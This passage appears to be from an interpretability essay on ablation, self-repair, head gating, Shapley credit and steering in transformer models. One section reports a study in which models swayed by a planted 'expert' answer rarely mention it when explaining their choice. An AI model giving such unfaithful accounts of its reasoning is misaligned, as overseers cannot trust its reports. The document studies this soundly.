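In other cases, a general description that was true of the larger unit is not true of the smaller ones. The matrix that copied "Mary" and "John" followed one simple rule, which was to copy whatever name it received. The split that needs the fewest pieces has one piece for each name, and neither piece copies names in general. We can recover the rule only by noticing that every piece writes the name it reads, which is a fact about the whole set. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping pieces that matter at the same position in a text, but it would probably leave these two apart, because "Mary" and "John" occupy different positions.

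Like heads, small units can have different roles in different combinations. The query piece that helps direct attention to recent tokens matters at 97 per cent of positions. Combined with a different key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, it helps direct attention to the last boundary between parts of a text. The query piece performs the same calculation each time, but the key piece determines which behaviour results, so we have to specify the key piece to say what the query piece contributes.

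## Whether a general description predicts what interventions do

A causal explanation should predict what altering the component would change. The description "copies names with a strength of 5" does this for the toy head's own output. Its implications for the network's output are less clear, because later components use the head's output and may contribute differently when it changes.

### A head that adds 3 but costs only 1

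Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of "Mary". We ablate it, expecting the score to fall by 3, but it falls by only 1. Changes later in the network have made up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish an ablation's direct effect, for which every other component keeps its original value, from its total effect, which includes the responses of later components. Here the direct effect is −3 and the total effect is −1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by subtracting one from the other:

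self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2

The same figures can arise in different ways. A backup head might contribute nothing while the first head is working and add 2 when the first head is ablated. Or a later component might erase part of what the first head writes, subtracting 2 on every ordinary run and nothing after the ablation.

| Other component | Head adds | Other component adds | Total before ablation | Total after ablation |
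|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| An eraser | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The ablation causes a drop of 1 in both rows, and the head's direct effect is also the same. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at what the other component contributes on an ordinary run.

Some self-repair involves no other component. Before the final matrix, the network divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides what remains by a smaller number. Suppose "Mary" has a score of 10, and the head supplies 3 of it. If the divisor falls by 22 per cent, the remaining 7 becomes 9, and the ablation again lowers the score by only 1. Real changes in the divisor are usually much smaller, but they affect the whole score. Using a rough measure, Rushing and Nanda found that in many layers rescaling made up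 for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, ablating one layer at a time. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes acted as a backup and contributed more. Later feed-forward networks that had been acting as erasers, lowering the favoured token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

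Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on general text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablation sometimes improved the prediction. They asked whether a head with a large direct effect and complete self-repair is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for". An interventionist would count such a head as a direct cause of the score, even though ablating it doesn't change the score when the rest of the model can respond.

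Self-repair is as much of a problem for exact figures as for general descriptions. Someone who reads that a head contributed 3 to the output could wrongly conclude that removing the head would lower the output by 3. We can predict the total effect from either kind of statement only if we also know how later components respond, and a general description can provide some of that information. For example, McDougall and colleagues' rule that certain heads suppress copied tokens explains part of what happens when researchers ablate the name movers.

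### Whether compensation is something new

If a component began to do something new only after an ablation, we could not have predicted it from its behaviour on ordinary runs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is usually nothing new. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of its preference for the right answer. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they varied it by an amount λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer separates true from false, and at −1 it is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured what later units contributed at each setting, and the results lay close to a straight line:

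contribution = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. The eraser in the example has own = 0 and γ = −2. It contributes −2 at full strength, −1 at half strength and 0 when the signal is gone, so it follows the same rule throughout. A component that switched on would instead keep its usual value until the signal became weak enough, then change.

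Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted to the units' contributions at three settings predicted their contributions at two new settings, with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. Units whose weights were better aligned with the neurons' output tended to respond more strongly. This is good evidence for general descriptions, because a short rule predicted the results of interventions not used to find it.

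However, they chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other units may behave differently. The response also levels off when λ goes below −1. A straight line alone doesn't establish that a unit was opposing the signal all along. With own = 2 and γ = −2, a unit contributes nothing on an ordinary run and 2 when the signal is gone, just as the backup in the table does.

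In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied such backups in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main name movers changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual ablations added together. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if we measure each component separately in the intact model.

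To find backups, the researchers ablated each candidate head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them. A head that matters more without them is probably a backup. This method ranked a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

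Both kinds of compensation can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from a small model, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression almost disappeared.

### Masked and finkish dispositions

Philosophers have long discussed dispositions that are present but fail to show. A masked disposition is prevented from showing by something else, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A finkish disposition would disappear as soon as its stimulus arrived. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so that touching the wire never produces a current.

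Erasure resembles masking. If the manifestation of copying is a rise in the final score, an eraser partly masks it, because the head adds 3 and only 1 remains. If the manifestation is what the head itself adds, the eraser masks nothing. An ordinary ablation masks copying more completely. It replaces the head's output but leaves its weights alone, so the head still has the causal basis for copying, but the copying can't affect anything.

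Finkish dispositions have no close parallel in a normal run, because the weights don't change while the model processes a sentence. For a head's copying to be finkish, a program would have to detect when the head attends to a name and then overwrite the head's weights.

A dormant backup head may simply lack its stimulus, like the glass in the cupboard. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers copy names in other texts. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the main name movers receive, the heads began to copy names in the indirect-object task too. This test is rather drastic, since it is the same as deleting everything between the two groups of heads. But it suggests that the description "copies names" is true of both groups.

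Self-repair differs from masks and finks in which conditional it makes false. A mask or a fink makes it false that the glass would break if struck, or that current would flow if someone touched the wire. Self-repair makes it false that the score would fall by 3 if we removed the head, which is not part of what it means to copy names. A better comparison is with a stone that breaks a window just before a second stone would have hit it. The first stone broke the window, even though the window would have broken without it.

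Unlike packing, which can be removed without changing the glass, the components that compensate for a head are part of the network and may have other functions. Removing them to expose the head's contribution can therefore change other behaviour as well.

### Learning which heads a task needs

Ablating heads one at a time can also miss redundancy. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out, when two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both may have a large one. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) deal with this by adjusting all the heads together.

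They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and leave the model's weights unchanged. An automatic procedure adjusts the gates so that the model gives the right text for a task as high a probability as possible. But a gate might stay near 1 just because the head makes no difference. The researchers therefore fit the gates in stages:

1. They fit the gates to the task alone.
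2. Starting from the result, they fit them again with a slight push towards 1, which gives the values G⁺.
3. Starting from the same result, they fit them with a slight push towards 0, which gives the values G⁻.

A head that matters resists at least one of the pushes, while a head that makes no difference moves with both. The gate values below are invented.

| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Effect of ablation on performance |
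|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.97 | 0.94 | Makes it worse |
| Interfering | 0.05 | 0.02 | Improves it |
| Irrelevant | 0.98 | 0.04 | None |

The score for facilitation is G⁻, and the score for interference is 1 − G⁺. Nam and colleagues tested the classes by switching heads on and off, and performance changed as the table predicts. But they kept the other heads at their fitted values, so the test doesn't establish that a head would have the same effect in the unaltered model.

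In Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method classified about a quarter of the heads as facilitating and nearly two thirds as irrelevant for tasks about syntax and common sense. For mathematics, it classified just over half as facilitating. These proportions were very similar across the models.

The classes of individual heads were much less stable. The researchers repeated the fitting ten times for each task, with different random seeds. These results are percentages of the largest model's heads, where a head counts as in a class if its score was at least 0.5.

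| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 | 21.2 |

For syntax, the percentages of heads that received each label in at least one run add up to 127.7, so at least 27.7 per cent of the heads must have received both labels, almost certainly in different runs. The weights were the same in every run, so "facilitating" is a role that depends on which other heads are active, rather than a disposition that a head has because of its own weights.

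Redundancy explains part of this variation. If either of two copying heads is enough, one run may keep the first and another run the second. Redundancy doesn't explain why a head would change from facilitating to interfering. Perhaps a copying head helps when another head directs its attention to the right name, but does harm when the gates have turned that head off. The inhibition heads that slightly hurt performance on the coloured-objects task were a similar case. Some of the variation may also come from imperfect fitting.

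This counts against labels such as "a head for syntax" when they rest on a single run. It doesn't make "copies names" false of a head, because the method doesn't examine what heads compute, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same gates and classes to correct overconfident errors, so stability matters in practice.

A variant of the method better predicted the effects of an intervention on a new task. Nam and colleagues gave a model simple tasks, such as producing plurals, using either ten examples or an instruction with one example. They used five tasks to fit gates that would stop the model learning from examples but let it follow instructions. When they applied the same gates to a sixth task, accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions often stayed close to normal.

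The separation was not always as clear. For plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98 to 21 per cent. Still, the general description "these heads help the model to infer a task from examples" correctly predicted what would happen in a case that was not used to choose the heads.

### Dividing the credit between parts that interact

If a component's effect depends on which others are present, we can average over the possibilities. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, do this with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the components to the network one at a time, in some order. Each receives credit for the improvement when it joins:

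credit = V(S with the component) − V(S)

Here S is the set of components already present, and V is how well the network performs with that set. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

We can calculate this for the head that adds 3. With the backup, V is 3 for the head alone, 2 for the backup alone and 3 for both. If the head joins first, it receives 3 and the backup receives 0. If the backup joins first, it receives 2 and the head receives 1. With the eraser, V is 3 for the head alone, 0 for the eraser alone and 1 for both.

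| Other component | Credit if head joins first (head / other) | Credit if other joins first (head / other) | Shapley values (head / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup | 3 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| An eraser | 3 / −2 | 1 / 0 | 2 / −1 |

The Shapley values always add up to the performance of the whole set. The backup's value is positive and differs from the eraser's, even though ablating the backup in the intact network would change nothing.

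Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral, a language model whose layers each contain eight alternative subnetworks, or "experts", two of which process any given token. One expert in an early layer was especially important for arithmetic, language identification and factual questions. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16 per cent from a baseline of 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven in its layer made little difference. The same early-layer experts tended to matter for all these tasks, whereas experts in later layers tended to matter for only one domain.

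The researchers then used the experts' credit on arithmetic to predict which experts would matter for school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 experts with the least credit did about as much harm as removing a single expert with high credit, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The lowest scores predicted the effects less reliably, since removing the bottom expert slightly improved accuracy but removing the bottom five reduced it by about 4 per cent.

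A Shapley value is weak as a causal explanation because it can divide credit sensibly without predicting what an intervention will do. The head's value is 2, but removing it lowers performance by 1 when the other component is present and by 3 when it is absent. The average also counts orders in which most of the network is missing, although the network never runs that way in normal use. The calculation is also slow. Dixit and colleagues sampled only 1,000 of the possible orders of Mixtral's 256 experts, and this still took nearly nine days on one processor. They add that the method identifies what each unit contributes but doesn't explain how.

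### Importance without the claimed content

Sometimes an intervention has the expected effect for the wrong reason. Suppose we ablate a component we call "the head for indirect objects", and the network then gets indirect objects wrong. This result would seem to support the label even if the network needed the head to write any sensible text at all. Li and Subramani's overlapping circuits had this problem.

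Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard of evidence for ruling this out. Researchers should compare each intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but lacks the content in question:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

If patching a supposed name-copying head changes a margin by 2, and patching in equally unusual values that carry no name changes it by 1.5, only 0.5 counts as evidence about names. The right control depends on the evidence:

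- If a few components account for most of an effect, the control is a set of similar components in the same layers that are equally important in general.
- If patching in values from another run changes the output, the controls are values with different content and neutral values.
- If a direction in the network predicts some content, the control is a direction found by the same procedure after scrambling the labels.

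Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to a question about how models explain their own answers. When a multiple-choice question included the claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, three models became 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. They hardly ever mentioned the expert when asked for their reasons. The question was whether the computation that produced the explanation still used the information about which answer the expert had named.

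In one model, a direction predicted that information very accurately (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and changing the model's values along it clearly affected the explanation. The effect was larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced between 61 and 76 per cent of it. Most of the effect evidently had nothing to do with which answer the expert had named.

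Eftekharizadeh stresses that the content might still play a part when a model fails such a test, since it might act through an untested route. Passing isn't conclusive either. A fourth model passed one test, but the intervention and the control had changed its values by different amounts.

Descriptions that mention content predict the direction of a change as well as its size. If the toy head copies names, patching in its output from a sentence about Anna should raise the score of "Anna" in particular. If the head were important only in general, patching might disrupt the answer, but we would have no reason to expect it to favour "Anna". Interchange interventions test for this kind of change.

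### Written descriptions and steering

When a language model has written a description of a feature, researchers often test it by how well another model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain what this kind of evidence supports by distinguishing three types of claim:

- An association: the feature tends to be active when the model refuses a request.
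- An effect of intervention: changing the feature changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
- A counterfactual: on this particular prompt, the model would have refused if the feature had been stronger.

A description that predicts a feature's activation supports only an association, so it doesn't confirm the feature's causal role. Joshi and colleagues also cite a finding that such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

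Anyone can rerun a network on the same prompt with one value changed, so the view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data seems too pessimistic about single outputs. It is harder to know that the change altered only what the description mentions.

Steering tests a description directly: an experimenter adds a feature's direction to the residual stream and observes how the output changes. The description "names of people" might predict the activation of two features equally well, even though strengthening one makes another name more likely and strengthening the other makes it less likely. A description that includes the effect, such as "active on names, and makes another name less likely", would distinguish the two features while still being general.

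Some evidence suggests that this gap matters outside invented examples. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which researchers could accurately predict a concept from a direction, but steering along that direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues take a step towards closing the gap by describing separately what neurons respond to and what they affect. However, they scored their descriptions against estimated contributions, which are easier to predict than the effects of strengthening a neuron well beyond its usual range.

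Even an accurate description of what a feature writes may not predict the effect of steering, because the next layer may remove what the feature wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just wrote. This happens on ordinary runs, without ablation, and the correction grows as the previous layer's contribution grows. GPT-2, the model in which the best-known circuits were found, was one of the two exceptions.

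Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why feature descriptions are often vague and why researchers have to amplify features enormously to steer a model. The average correction seems too small to explain the need for such large amplification. The outputs of neighbouring layers typically have a cosine similarity of about −0.2, so if they are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. A feature added at strength 10 would be reduced to 8, and the experimenter would need to add only 12.5 to get the full effect.

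But the correction varies by direction, and in some directions the next layer removes about as much as the previous one added. A description of a feature in one of those directions could be right about when the feature is active and what it writes, even though steering with the feature at ordinary strength would do almost nothing.
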